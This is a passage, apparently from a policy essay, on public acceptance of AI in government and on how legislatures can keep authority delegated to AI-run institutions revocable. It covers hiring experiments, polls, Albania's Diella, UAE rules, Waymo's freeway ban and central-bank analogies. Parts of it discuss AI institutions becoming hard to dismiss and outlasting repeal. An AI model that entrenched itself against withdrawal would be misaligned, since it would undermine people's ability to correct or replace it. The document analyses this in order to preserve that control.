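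The average includes two groups with opposite preferences. In the crime version, about a third of respondents believed that algorithms do better than judges in the real world, both at keeping crime down and at treating racial groups equally. They chose the algorithm 56% of the time. About 40% believed that judges do better at both, and they chose the judge 63% of the time. Many respondents apparently relied on their existing beliefs as well as the figures they were shown. If so, part of the apparent preference for humans as such is a belief that humans perform better, which a long public record could change. But the researchers asked about these beliefs after the choices, so some people may have adjusted their beliefs to fit their choices.

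Respondents gave little weight to equal treatment, even though the survey had explained that unequal rates of wrongful detention raise concerns about racial discrimination. In their choices, removing a 20-point gap between white and minority defendants counted for no more than cutting both groups' rates by three points. When the researchers asked directly about priorities, more people put equal error rates first (26%) than low error rates (20%), the reverse of how they had chosen. Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) similarly found, in *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, that support for algorithms designed to affect different groups equally fell sharply as their accuracy fell further behind that of the alternative.

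The experiment gave respondents exact error rates, which made performance much easier to judge than it is in practice. Bansak and Paulson acknowledge that someone first has to produce such evidence and get the public to believe it. They also left out procedure. None of the defendants could appeal, and respondents were judging decisions about other people.

### What job seekers want from a hiring system

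Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, filled both gaps. They asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two hiring systems they would rather face. Many would already have encountered AI in hiring, since the share of American organisations using it in personnel work rose from 26% in 2024 to 43% in 2025. Wrongful rejection is also a familiar problem. In an earlier survey of executives in three countries, 88% agreed that recruitment software screens out qualified people whose CVs don't match the job description exactly.

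Each participant made eight choices. The systems varied randomly in six ways, including how often they rejected qualified applicants (10%, 20% or 30%) and whether the AI decided alone. This was a conjoint experiment like the one by Adserà and colleagues, but here each effect is a change in the chance that a participant would choose a system. An effect of 0.156 means the feature raised that chance by 15.6 percentage points.

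| Change to the hiring system | Effect on the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| A human is involved in the decision, instead of AI alone | 0.272 |
| Rejected applicants can ask a human to look again (appeal) | 0.156 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start (opt-out) | 0.129 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 0.128 |
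| An independent body audits the system for bias | 0.068 |

Participants valued involving a human about as much as avoiding two thirds of the worst system's wrongful rejections. This is an average, which a minority with very strong views can shift, so it doesn't show that most applicants would accept one in exchange for the other. Participants cared least about the audit, which New York City's law on hiring software requires. An audit may make a system fairer to whole groups, but an applicant can't use it to challenge her own rejection.

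The preference for humans was much stronger here (27 points) than in Bansak and Paulson's experiment (8 or fewer). One likely reason is that these participants were choosing who would judge them, and people may accept an algorithm more readily when it judges someone else. The comparison is rough because Bansak and Paulson offered a human instead of an algorithm, while most of the human involvement here was in addition to an algorithm.

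### Whether an appeal is only for correcting mistakes

The study's main purpose was to find out why people value procedure. One explanation is that procedures correct mistakes. On this view, an applicant wants an appeal because the system might wrongly reject her, so she would have less reason to want one if the system made fewer mistakes. The other is that she values being able to respond to the decision whether or not doing so changes the outcome, perhaps because the opportunity treats her as someone whose view counts. Research on procedural justice has long suggested the second explanation.

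The two explanations lead to different predictions about what happens as errors rise. If a system wrongly rejects a share *e* of qualified applicants and an appeal corrects a share *s* of those mistakes, the appeal rescues *e* × *s* of all qualified applicants. If *s* is one half, that is 5 in 100 when the error rate is 10%, and 15 in 100 when it is 30%. Someone who wanted an appeal only to correct mistakes should therefore value it three times as much at the higher rate. Given the average effect of 0.156, this would mean an effect of about 0.08 at the lowest error rate and 0.23 at the highest.

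Wang and colleagues found no such rise. Because a study can miss a difference simply by being too small, they also ran an equivalence test to check whether the data could rule out a change larger than 0.05, a limit they had set before looking at the data. For an appeal, the data ruled out a change in value larger than even 0.03, which is less than a fifth of the rise that the error-correction explanation predicts in this example. The data also ruled out changes larger than 0.03 for the opt-out and 0.05 for the audit.

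The correction of mistakes could still explain the result. Applicants might have assumed that a careless employer would also handle appeals carelessly. If they expected 60% of appeals to succeed at the best system and only 20% at the worst, appeals would overturn the mistaken rejections of 6 in 100 qualified applicants at both. Or they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate. Applicants weren't told how well appeals worked or how long they took, so the experiment can't exclude either possibility.

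In the researchers' main analysis, the appeal mattered slightly more to applicants when a human had made the original decision. In an alternative analysis, it mattered about the same either way. This makes it less likely that applicants wanted an appeal only to get a human to look at their case, because the appeal should then have mattered less when a human had already done so.

Even the best of these systems rejected one qualified applicant in ten. The value of an appeal was steady across error rates from 10% to 30%, but this does not show what it would be at an error rate of one in a thousand. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment by Anne-Marie Nussberger and others in which people valued being able to understand an AI system's decisions at every level of accuracy, but considered it less important when accuracy was higher. On the other hand, IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025*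 (2025) reports that 90% of Europeans would prefer an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. This is only a weak guide to how people would treat a nearly perfect system, because a boss also encourages and sympathises with people, and respondents may not have believed that an AI could be flawless.

Hiring also differs from government. Applicants who dislike one employer's system can try another employer, but residents usually can't choose a different tax office, so they might want to be able to appeal its decisions even more than applicants do. And employers don't claim to act in their applicants' name, so the experiment could not test whether people want a say in making the rules.

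### What the human in the process adds

The effect of human involvement followed a different pattern from those of the other features. It was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. Because of the final drop of about 0.05, human involvement narrowly failed the equivalence test that the appeal had passed. The effect should have risen with the error rate if people wanted a human to catch the machine's mistakes.

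The measured preference for human involvement fell only at the highest error rate, and the fall was not statistically significant in a second type of analysis, so it does not show that people want humans less when machines make more mistakes. The fall may also be partly an effect of arithmetic, because the published figures imply that participants chose an AI-only system with a 30% error rate only about one time in five. That left little room for it to do even worse against systems with a human.

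The human could be involved in two ways. In one version, the AI made suggestions and a human decided. In the other, the AI screened applicants first and a human chose among those who passed, so no human reviewed the applicants the AI rejected. The first version was only slightly more popular, with an effect of 0.287 against 0.257, and the gap did not widen as errors became more common, even though an applicant afraid of a wrongful rejection should have strongly preferred it.

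Participants seem to have given much credit to a human who, in the second version, could do nothing for a wrongly rejected applicant. They may not have noticed the difference, or they may have cared more about having a person somewhere in the process than about what that person did. Either way, an AI-run institution might win much of the acceptance that people give to human decisions if an official signed its decisions. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that human reviewers often defer to the recommendations they are supposed to check. They also cite a study by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, who found that adding a human made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate. A government that wanted both accuracy and approval might be tempted to keep the human but make sure she rarely intervened.

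### More trust and less control

The hiring experiment measured which system people preferred. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) examined how a government's use of AI changes people's view of that government, with about 1,200 participants in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of government work, covering tax administration, welfare claims and bail assessments. Some descriptions had human officials doing the work as they do now. Others had AI doing routine parts and explained the benefits, such as greater efficiency. A third set described the same benefits but added a paragraph about one of three risks: that the government would become dependent on AI and lose its own expertise, that people could not properly challenge the decisions, or that nobody could see how the system reached them.

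Reading about AI and its benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also made people feel that they had less control. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement with statements such as "we are losing control over the important decisions of government" rose from 4.14 to about 4.5. Both effects appeared for tax, welfare and bail decisions.

When the description mentioned a risk as well as the benefits, trust fell below its level for human officials. Participants' sense of lost control rose to about 5.4 regardless of which risk they read about. Between 66% and 70% of them wanted the state to use less AI, whereas 45% of those who read about human officials wanted it to use more.

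Wuttke and colleagues describe a pattern they call "failure by success". An AI system makes a public service more efficient, people trust the government more, and the government uses AI more widely. People then become more aware of what they can no longer check, challenge or reverse, and their trust falls. This would matter a great deal for an institution whose claim to authority rests on results, because good results would lead to the loss of trust.

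But the experiment did not observe this sequence. Different people read different descriptions on the same day, and the researchers inferred that a public with more experience of AI would react like the participants who had read about its risks. People might equally get used to AI systems, or stop thinking about the risks if nothing went wrong. To tell which happens, a study would have to follow the same residents for several years while their tax office or benefits agency introduced AI.

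The rise in trust may also have other explanations. No group read about human officials becoming more efficient, so participants may have been responding to the better service rather than to the AI. One of the two statements used to measure trust was that the government can make "quick and good decisions", which is close to the benefit participants had just read about. Similarly, no group read a warning about human officials, who can also be hard to understand or challenge. The increase in perceived loss of control is harder to dismiss, because it occurred even when the description of AI was entirely favourable. A merely positive reaction to good news would have reduced it.

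### Polls on letting AI govern

Polls cover more countries than these experiments, but their results depend heavily on the wording. In January 2019 IE University in Spain surveyed 2,500 adults in seven European countries. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of them would prefer AI to make policy decisions instead of politicians. But Starke and Lünich quote the survey as finding that 25% were "somewhat or totally in favor" of letting an AI make important decisions about running their country. Someone could favour that without wanting to replace politicians, as with Pew's question about rule by experts.

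The university has repeated its survey with different questions, so the results don't form a trend. Apolitical's *Report shows wide generational "AI divide"*, an announcement of the 2024 edition, reports that 34% of young Europeans would trust an AI app to vote on their behalf. A far larger share of people of all ages were comfortable with AI doing narrower tasks, such as helping job seekers find openings (79%) or improving city traffic flow (77%). In the 2025 edition, 81% would not trust AI to manage their personal finances. People seem to judge each task separately, so their support for AI in traffic control is weak evidence that they would accept its control of a budget.

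The Collective Intelligence Project regularly surveys people around the world about AI. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on more than 6,000 participants in 70 countries, reports that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, also from the project, reports that participants trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots.

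The 58% figure probably comes from a separate question about chatbots, not from asking people to choose between chatbots and elected officials. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that in one round of the same project, with about 1,050 participants, 58% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28% trusted elected officials to do so. If the questions were separate, the share who trusted the chatbot but not the officials could be anywhere between 30% and 58%, depending on how many people trusted both. The Collective Intelligence Project itself has also published lower figures for trust in chatbots, of 50% and 55%.

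Trusting a chatbot to act in one's interests differs from wanting it to govern. A chatbot answers one person's questions, usually in a way meant to please her, whereas a government has to refuse some people what they want and make them comply. The project also asked whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives could. 38% agreed, and agreement rose slightly in each round between March and August 2025. But people can believe that AI could decide better without accepting its decisions as binding.

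Elected politicians are also a low bar for AI to clear. The OECD's *The evolution of trust in the national legislature and its drivers* (2026) reports that only 37% of people across its member countries have high or moderately high trust in their parliament. The figure has been fairly stable since 2021, so chatbots have so far become popular without a general collapse of trust in parliaments.

Trust in chatbots doesn't extend to the companies behind them. Only about 34% of the Collective Intelligence Project's participants trusted AI companies. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) ranks AI as the tenth most distrusted of 198 business categories that the polling firm tracks. People who like their chatbot might therefore object to an AI-run institution once they learned which company had built it.

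### Attitudes and behaviour

Almost 60% of the studies in the review by Biały and colleagues were surveys, and another 12% were survey experiments. In most of this research, people say what they would accept, and their answers have no consequences for them. There is less evidence about what people do, and its findings are mixed.

People use AI more readily than they approve of it. Laughlin found that trust in the AI industry weakened after October 2025 while the share of people who said they used AI kept rising. Job seekers in Wang's study rated the legitimacy of AI hiring at 2.85 out of 5, but their willingness to apply to employers that use it at 3.24. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but intended to apply anyway, perhaps because they needed a job. An employer that counted applications, or a government that counted visits to its AI-run benefits office, would be measuring reliance and could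 easily mistake it for allegiance.

Voters have shown less enthusiasm for AI than polls might suggest. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) notes that AI candidates have done poorly in elections. In 2018, a candidate for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promised to let AI guide the city's policies and lost heavily. In Britain's 2024 general election, a businessman who stood as "AI Steve" and promised to let an AI system collect voters' views won fewer than 200 votes. But most unknown candidates without a major party lose whatever they promise. Gudiño-Rosero also mentions a 2024 study in which over 60% of people approved of a more modest arrangement that no election has offered, with politicians given 75% of the weight in a decision and AI the other 25%.

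In 2020, California voters rejected a plan to replace cash bail with algorithms that would assess each defendant's risk. Bansak and Paulson recount that opponents spent roughly $10 million on a campaign that portrayed the algorithms as discriminatory, and made bias against minorities and the poor their main argument in the official voter guide. Yet in Bansak and Paulson's own experiment, equal treatment influenced choices less than any other consideration. Voters were also deciding whether to keep cash bail, so the result didn't reflect their views on algorithms alone. But the contrast suggests that it matters who presents the evidence. The experiment showed every figure in the same small table, whereas a campaign can choose the most damaging one and repeat it for months.

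Behaviour in some laboratory experiments supports the idea that people value control for its own sake. Wang and colleagues cite experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and others, who found that people tend to abandon a forecasting algorithm once they see it make a mistake. People were far more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the adjustment allowed was too small to noticeably improve them. This resembles the steady value that job seekers placed on an appeal. It also means that an institution could win people over by giving them control that changes very little.

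Allegiance concerns how people respond when a decision goes against them, but few studies have examined this. An experiment in Fulay (2026), *AI and Collective Decisions*, comes close. An AI interviewer collected people's personal experiences of policy issues, and a separate display then showed the predicted support for each policy next to the experiences behind it. All 181 participants faced decisions that went against their stated preferences, but those who used the display thought the process more legitimate and said they understood other people's views better. However, the AI helped participants see why others disagreed with them rather than making the decisions itself, and participants did not have to give up any money, time or freedom to show that they accepted the result.

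## Delegated authority that voters can take back

People who lose out under an AI system's decision may accept it more readily if they can vote out whoever gave the system its job. Suppose the shopkeeper's town council passes a by-law that lets an AI-run transport body close streets for three years. When that body closes her street, she has to comply because the council is entitled to regulate streets and has delegated some of that power to the body. The body's record may explain why the council chose it, but if the council repealed the by-law, nobody would have to follow the body's next order, however good it was. An institution whose authority came from performing well would still have that authority after the repeal.

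Christoph Engel describes how German constitutional law delegates authority that voters can take back. Voters elect parliament, which passes the statutes that allow officials to interfere with freedom or property. Each official owes their post to a government that parliament put in office. Private bodies can exercise public power only by exception, and the state must explicitly justify the exception, for instance by citing their superior expertise.

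A legal right to take power back may be useless if nobody else can do the work. So for any AI-run institution, it matters both who may withdraw its authority and what would happen right afterward.

### What central banks may decide

The Jakarta Post's *Make way for the AI-Raj* (2026) describes a proposal in which humans would set a society's basic goals and AI would find the most efficient way to reach them. Such a system would draw its legitimacy from outcomes. Independent central banks already separate goals from means similarly, but their authority comes from legislation.

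Under a 1998 Act of Parliament, the British government sets the Bank of England's inflation target, now 2%, and a committee of nine sets interest rates. Ministers can't dismiss committee members for decisions they dislike. In return, the Bank publishes minutes, its officials answer questions from a parliamentary committee, and the governor has to write an open letter to the finance minister whenever inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point. In extreme economic circumstances, the Treasury can give the Bank orders. Those orders lapse after 28 days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after three months in any case. Parliament could also rewrite the Act by an ordinary majority.

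It may seem odd for a parliament to weaken its own control on purpose. The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone explained it by credibility. A government that promises low inflation has a reason to break the promise before an election, because an unexpected boost to spending raises output and employment for a while. In a standard economic model of the problem, the government tries to minimise

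*π*² + *b*(*π* − *πᵉ* − *k*)²

where *π* is inflation above the target, *πᵉ* is what people expected, *k* is how far the government would like to push output above its normal level, and *b* is the weight it gives to output. Only surprise inflation raises output. Once people have learned to expect what the government does, the surprise disappears and inflation settles at *π* = *bk*. If *b* is 1 and *k* is 3, the country gets three points of extra inflation and no extra output. An official who gave output a weight of only 0.2 would produce 0.6 points, also with no loss of output. In this model voters do better by appointing someone who cares less about output than they do, and then leaving that person alone.

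Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. Critics such as Adam Posen replied that countries where powerful groups dislike inflation tend to have both low inflation and an independent bank, so independence may reduce inflation less than the correlation suggests.

Majone distinguished an agent, who follows instructions, from a trustee, who holds power for a stated purpose and can serve it only if free from instructions. If a minister could overrule the central bank, the bank's promise would be no more credible than the minister's. But he thought trustees should handle only policies that can benefit nearly everyone, and that majorities should decide who gains at whose expense. Central banks already strain this limit, since higher interest rates help savers and hurt borrowers.

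Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, turned such ideas into a set of tests in *Unelected Power* (2018). He argues that legislators should insulate an agency from politics only if they can state a clear goal, public preferences about that goal are settled, the agency's tools can be expected to work, and the agency won't have to make major choices about distribution or values. A further condition is that politicians can't credibly commit themselves to the goal. The need for expertise alone doesn't justify insulating an agency, because ministers can hire experts and take their advice.

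This makes it hard to justify putting an AI system beyond politicians' reach only because it decides better. If an AI system judged benefit claims more accurately than officials do, Tucker's tests would support using it under the minister's direction. The case for insulating the system from ministers is stronger when it awards public contracts, because ministers are tempted to favour their friends.

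Inflation reached 11.1% in 2022, severely testing the Bank of England's authority. In the Bank's own survey, more people were dissatisfied than satisfied for the first time. Liz Truss promised to review the Bank's mandate while campaigning to become prime minister, but Parliament left it in place. The Bank had failed badly on its main measure, but it kept its powers because they rested on a statute. An institution whose authority rested only on its results could have defended itself only by arguing that someone else would have done worse.

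Voters can change some central banks' mandates more easily than others. The European Central Bank's mandate is set in a treaty, and all 27 member states of the European Union would have to agree to amend it. A single government could therefore block a change that most Europeans wanted.

### Why a capable agent is hard to dismiss

Kenneth Abbott, Philipp Genschel, Duncan Snidal and Bernhard Zangl describe a more general trade-off between competence and control in *The Governor's Dilemma* (2020). Rulers govern through intermediaries because they lack something, such as expertise, credibility or the capacity to act on the ground. The more of it an intermediary has, the more useful it is, but the more safely it can ignore instructions, because the ruler can't easily do without it. Tight control makes an intermediary obey but stops it from using or developing its abilities. For example, a city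 that required a human to approve every traffic light change would keep full control but would have no reason to use AI.

They also distinguish granting authority to an intermediary from enlisting one that already has authority. A government agency loses its powers when the law granting them is repealed, but a warlord paid to police a province keeps his men even if the government stops paying him. An AI-run institution might begin like the agency and become more like the warlord if residents, businesses and bailiffs got so used to following it that they continued after the law was repealed.

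A government can also lose its alternative to an AI system without any change in the law. Suppose a benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a year. Human staff get 8% of them wrong and an AI system gets 3% wrong, so switching to AI prevents 5,000 errors a year. Then someone tampers with the system, and it wrongly refuses another 6,000 claims a year. It now makes 9,000 errors where the old staff would make 8,000, so the agency should bring them back. But if the tampering happens ten years later, most of the experienced staff have left and those who remain would make 15,000 errors, so an agency that only counted errors would keep the corrupted system.

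The example of central banks suggests that the dilemma isn't hopeless. Central bankers are highly competent, but many other economists can do similar work, so a parliament that dismissed the whole committee could replace it. An AI system might be even easier to replace if several companies could supply one. The theory concerns people and organisations with aims of their own, so an AI system that reliably accepted correction would weaken the trade-off. But the company that sold it would still have a strong incentive to become indispensable.

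### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a chatbot called Diella as the world's first AI minister. Until then it had helped people use the government's online services. Rama promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) quotes the avatar's video message to parliament, "Judge me not by my origin, but by my function", which is the output argument in brief.

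The way Diella was created gives it no authority of its own. The president's decree approving the cabinet did not list Diella as a member, and made Rama responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning". DW adds that Albania's constitution requires ministers to be natural persons. Two weeks after the launch, AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* described the system as not really part of the government. Rama could switch it off at any time, and parliament could remove him from office.

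There are hardly any results to judge. In October 2025 DW found no evidence that Diella made decisions. More than a year after the launch, Rama was still describing plans in a speech published on a government page, Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. He announced that work on a new electronic procurement system was ready to begin. Diella would compile a file on each company from more than 40 public registers, so that firms no longer had to collect the papers, and was being prepared to help at every stage of a tender. According to the page, humans will keep making the decisions. The economy minister aims to bring AI into procurement the following autumn, apparently in 2027, according to another official page, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

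In the same speech Rama boasted that contracts negotiated without an open call had fallen from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% the previous year. Nearly all of that fall must have come before the chatbot Diella joined the government, but people could easily credit Diella with it anyway.

IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes. Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and the investigation was still under way in August 2026. Later that month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure, according to Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026). Using software doesn't remove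 the risk of bribery, because people still choose its data and instructions. A right of appeal also protects only those who dare to use it, and prosecutors suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop his appeals against the agency's tenders.

Opposition lawmakers walked out after the video message, though they also disputed the election that had produced the parliament. Tirana Times quotes a Facebook user who predicted that "the stealing will continue, but now the blame will go to Diella". Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* reports a similar worry that governments will use such avatars as scapegoats. These scattered comments don't show what most Albanians think.

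Tenders are one of the better cases for a trustee, because if Albanians can't trust ministers to award contracts fairly, whoever awards them should be independent of ministers. Oddly, the decree put Diella under Prime Minister Rama. A serious version would probably need its own statute, a board that he couldn't dismiss and a right of appeal to the courts.

### Lawmaking and cabinet advice in the Emirates

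The United Arab Emirates has given AI a more substantial role. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to suggest changes to the law. Schneier on Security's *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea* quotes the aim of speeding up legislation "by up to 70%" and reports that many people were astonished. That figure is a target for speed and doesn't show whether the laws would be better. In September 2026 the Cabinet added an adviser system with 32 AI assistants that analyse policies and legislation, recommend decisions and follow up on them (Al Amir, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*).

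At the same meeting the Cabinet reviewed figures showing 92% customer satisfaction with priority digital services. These figures cover tasks such as renewing a licence online and don't measure the quality of the AI's advice on legislation. Opinion about that advice is also hard to measure in a country that punishes criticism of the state.

According to Al Amir, in *UAE issues landmark law regulating AI use in federal entities*, a decree-law issued in December 2026 allows federal bodies to use AI in making decisions without amending the separate laws that govern them. But using AI does not count as delegating their powers, and AI systems may not exercise discretion. People affected by a decision must be told about any substantive part AI played in preparing it, and they keep their rights to object and seek review.

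These are sensible rules, but a law can't determine who really decides just by declaring it. The law requires human oversight in proportion to the risk, so a lot will depend on how often officials depart from the advice. The blanket permission is also the opposite of the German approach, in which parliament has to authorise each kind of interference by statute.

Mondaq's *Smart Legislation with Human Oversight* describes human lawmakers as the "source of legitimacy" in the Emirati scheme, but voters did not choose those lawmakers. Hereditary rulers head the state, and the partly elected national council only advises. The Cabinet can withdraw the AI system quickly, perhaps more quickly than a parliament could, but residents cannot force it to do so by voting.

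In 2023 a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write an ordinance about stolen water meters, and his colleagues passed it unanimously before he told them that ChatGPT had written it. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* describes it as the first law written entirely by AI. He should have told them before the vote, but the council's vote made it law, another vote can repeal it, and residents can replace the councillors.

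### Judges who consult AI

AI has entered courts largely because individual judges chose to use it. According to Schneier on Security, the first judge to do so publicly was a Colombian judge who consulted ChatGPT in 2023 in a dispute over the cost of an autistic child's treatment. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case the following year, accepted that he had made the decision himself, and told the judiciary to write guidelines. In the United States, the appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots in 2024 whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". He described their use in a separate opinion that did not decide the case.

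The authority in these cases belongs to the judge's office, and nobody has delegated any to the AI. As long as judges only consult the AI, its use is easy to end. A judge can stop asking, a higher court can overturn the ruling, and a legislature can restrict the practice. The closest thing to an AI judge is in private arbitration, where the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator in 2025 for construction disputes decided on documents alone. Both sides have to agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the result. Estonia denied in 2022 that it was building a "robot judge", though news stories since 2019 have often credited it with one.

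Few results have been documented, and some are embarrassing failures. In 2025 two American federal judges withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, and later told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI. Lawyers in the cases had noticed the mistakes. This check worked, in a sense, but only because the errors were conspicuous. If a chatbot had slanted a plausible argument slightly towards one side, probably no one would have noticed.

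Judges in many places have no duty to disclose that they consulted AI, so losing parties may not know they have anything to challenge. The Emirati decree-law requires more disclosure from officials than many democracies require from judges. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who wrote the essay, are comfortable with independent judges choosing their own tools, but worry about one company's product dominating the judiciary. Appeals would then offer less protection, because the higher court might use the same software and repeat the mistake.

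### A good record and a closed freeway

California's treatment of Waymo shows that a government can withdraw permission from an AI system even when its record appears excellent. Waymo's driverless cars give more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than with comparable human drivers. Yet on November 11, 2026, California barred the cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides across the country but kept operating on city streets.

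Someone who believed that results alone give a right to operate would find the freeway ban hard to justify, especially since Waymo says nobody was hurt. If human drivers are more dangerous than Waymo's cars on freeways too, the ban may even cause injuries. But the 82% figure also covers city streets, so it is a weaker guide to freeways, and an injury count is little evidence of whether a car will obey the police. The state had allowed the cars on the road on certain terms and could narrow those terms without proving that people drive better.

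California could also order Waymo's cars off its freeways with little disruption, because passengers could take another car or a slower route and no public service stopped. If the state had let human driving die out, the same order would have closed its freeways to nearly everyone. Waymo also decides only how its own cars drive, whereas an AI-run institution decides what other people must do. That gives a government more reason to keep the power to withdraw the institution's authority, and may make that power harder to use.

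### AI that helps people decide

AI can also strengthen the input side by helping people express what they want, or understand why others want something else. The experiment by Fulay and colleagues tested whether this help makes unwelcome decisions easier to accept. All 181 participants voted on three proposals, such as a $30 minimum wage, and all faced decisions they didn't want. About half had first taken a 45-minute interview with an AI, and about half used a display of other people's views and recorded experiences. Some did both and some did neither.

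The display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant to about the 76th percentile. Willingness to abide by the decision, which is closer to allegiance, rose by only 0.34, and that estimate was less certain. Participants' views on the policies hardly changed, so the display didn't raise trust by persuading them that the other side was right. But people without the display saw almost no reasons for the decision, so a page of written arguments might have had as much effect as the recordings.

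The interview made people feel more heard, but among those who had taken it, the display raised trust by only about 0.18. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and so reacted worse to losing. If larger samples show the same effect, giving people more say could sometimes make an unwelcome decision harder to accept.

To make sure that everyone lost, the researchers selected profiles so that each person saw a crowd that disagreed with them about the higher minimum wage. In a later interview, one participant said they had suspected that the figures were not real until they heard their own recording in the display. The recordings were genuine, but the researchers had arranged the balance of opinion in advance. A government could use the same method to win trust for a decision it had already made, so a real version would need an independent body to check whose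 voices the display included.

People can check some other tools for themselves. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) cites the Swiss city of Aarau, where a fairer voting method for public spending gave more residents a project they had supported. This method of equal shares gives every voter an equal part of the budget to spend on projects they like. Suppose 100 voters share $100,000 and each project costs $20,000. If 60 voters want five road projects and 40 want five park projects, funding the most popular projects produces five road projects. With equal shares, the road voters' $60,000 pays for three road projects and the park voters' $40,000 pays for two park projects. Large votes require a computer, but anyone with the ballots can repeat the calculation.

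Pournaras and colleagues also describe work on using AI to infer preferences that people have not stated, or to help them choose someone to vote on their behalf. This could make taking part easier, but the AI can guess wrong. In Fulay's experiment, the system predicted people's positions correctly 82% of the time. Participants could correct the position it predicted for them, but someone whose AI system votes for her on hundreds of questions may never check its predictions.

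### What keeps a delegation revocable

A legislature that delegates authority to an AI-run institution can attach terms that make the authority easier to take back. Each term has a drawback, usually the loss of some of the performance that made AI attractive.

| Term | What it secures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A goal written into law | Voters know what the system should achieve, and legislators can change it | The system may neglect whatever the goal leaves out |
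| An expiry date | The power ends unless legislators vote to renew it | Staff and suppliers can't plan far ahead |
| Appeal to people with their own staff | A person can get a wrong decision reversed | Decisions take longer, and reviewers sometimes reverse correct ones |
| Independent measurement | Overseers needn't rely on the system's account of itself | Auditors need money and access to private data |
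| Public ownership of records, and a second supplier | The government can change systems without starting again | It pays twice, and the second system may be worse |
| An emergency override | Ministers can stop the system the same day | Ministers may use it to protect themselves or their friends |
| Human staff who still decide some cases | Someone can take over the work | Those cases may get slower or worse decisions |

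A supplier's contract can also undermine a goal set in law. Schneier and Sanders describe an American programme that financially rewards vendors for using AI to reject requests for "wasteful" treatment under Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. Even if the law requires vendors to approve all necessary care, the payments give them a reason to judge less care necessary.

Expiry dates are useful mainly because they make an AI-run institution end if legislators do nothing. Its supporters then have to assemble a majority to keep it, rather than its opponents having to assemble one to end it. Renewal can become routine, though. The US Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, extended the powers repeatedly, and let them lapse only in 2020. Legislators also can't credibly threaten to let an institution expire if nobody else can do its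 job when the date arrives.

Appeals can correct individual decisions without stopping a bad system. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, used averaged income data to bill welfare recipients for debts that many did not owe. Tribunal members ruled against the method many times. The government chose not to challenge those rulings, which kept them out of public view, and went on sending bills until a court case in 2019. A law could require that all appeal results be published and that the system be suspended automatically if too many appeals succeed. The trigger should count only successful appeals, so that organised opponents can't set it off just by flooding the tribunal.

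Keeping a human institution ready is probably the most expensive term and the easiest to cut, since the staff seem unnecessary in a good year. Training alone may not keep them ready. In 2013 the American aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because continuous use of automation could erode their skills. The benefits agency could give its human staff a random tenth of the 100,000 claims. With error rates of 8% for people and 3% for the AI system, this would cause about 500 extra mistakes a year. It would also keep the staff in practice and let the agency constantly compare their results with the AI system's, so it could tell if the system got worse. The agency would have to explain to those 500 people that it had knowingly given them the less accurate decision-maker, and offer them a quick appeal.

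## How allegiance could shift influence while resource shares stay the same

Keeping human staff ready to take over helps only if people are willing to go back to them. Suppose most people came to prefer AI-run tribunals and agencies. The human-run ones might keep their buildings, staff and budgets but handle fewer cases every year. Humans would then decide much less while controlling the same amount of money.

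Whether this could happen across a whole society depends on how closely influence follows resources. A group's resource share is the fraction of money, computing power and other general-purpose means it controls. Influence over the future is flexible if its holder can decide later how to use it. For example, a charity with savings has flexible influence because its trustees can spend the money on whatever turns out to matter most. If they spend it all on a statue, the charity has still influenced the future, but it can no longer put that money to another use.

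### Copying an AI's strategy

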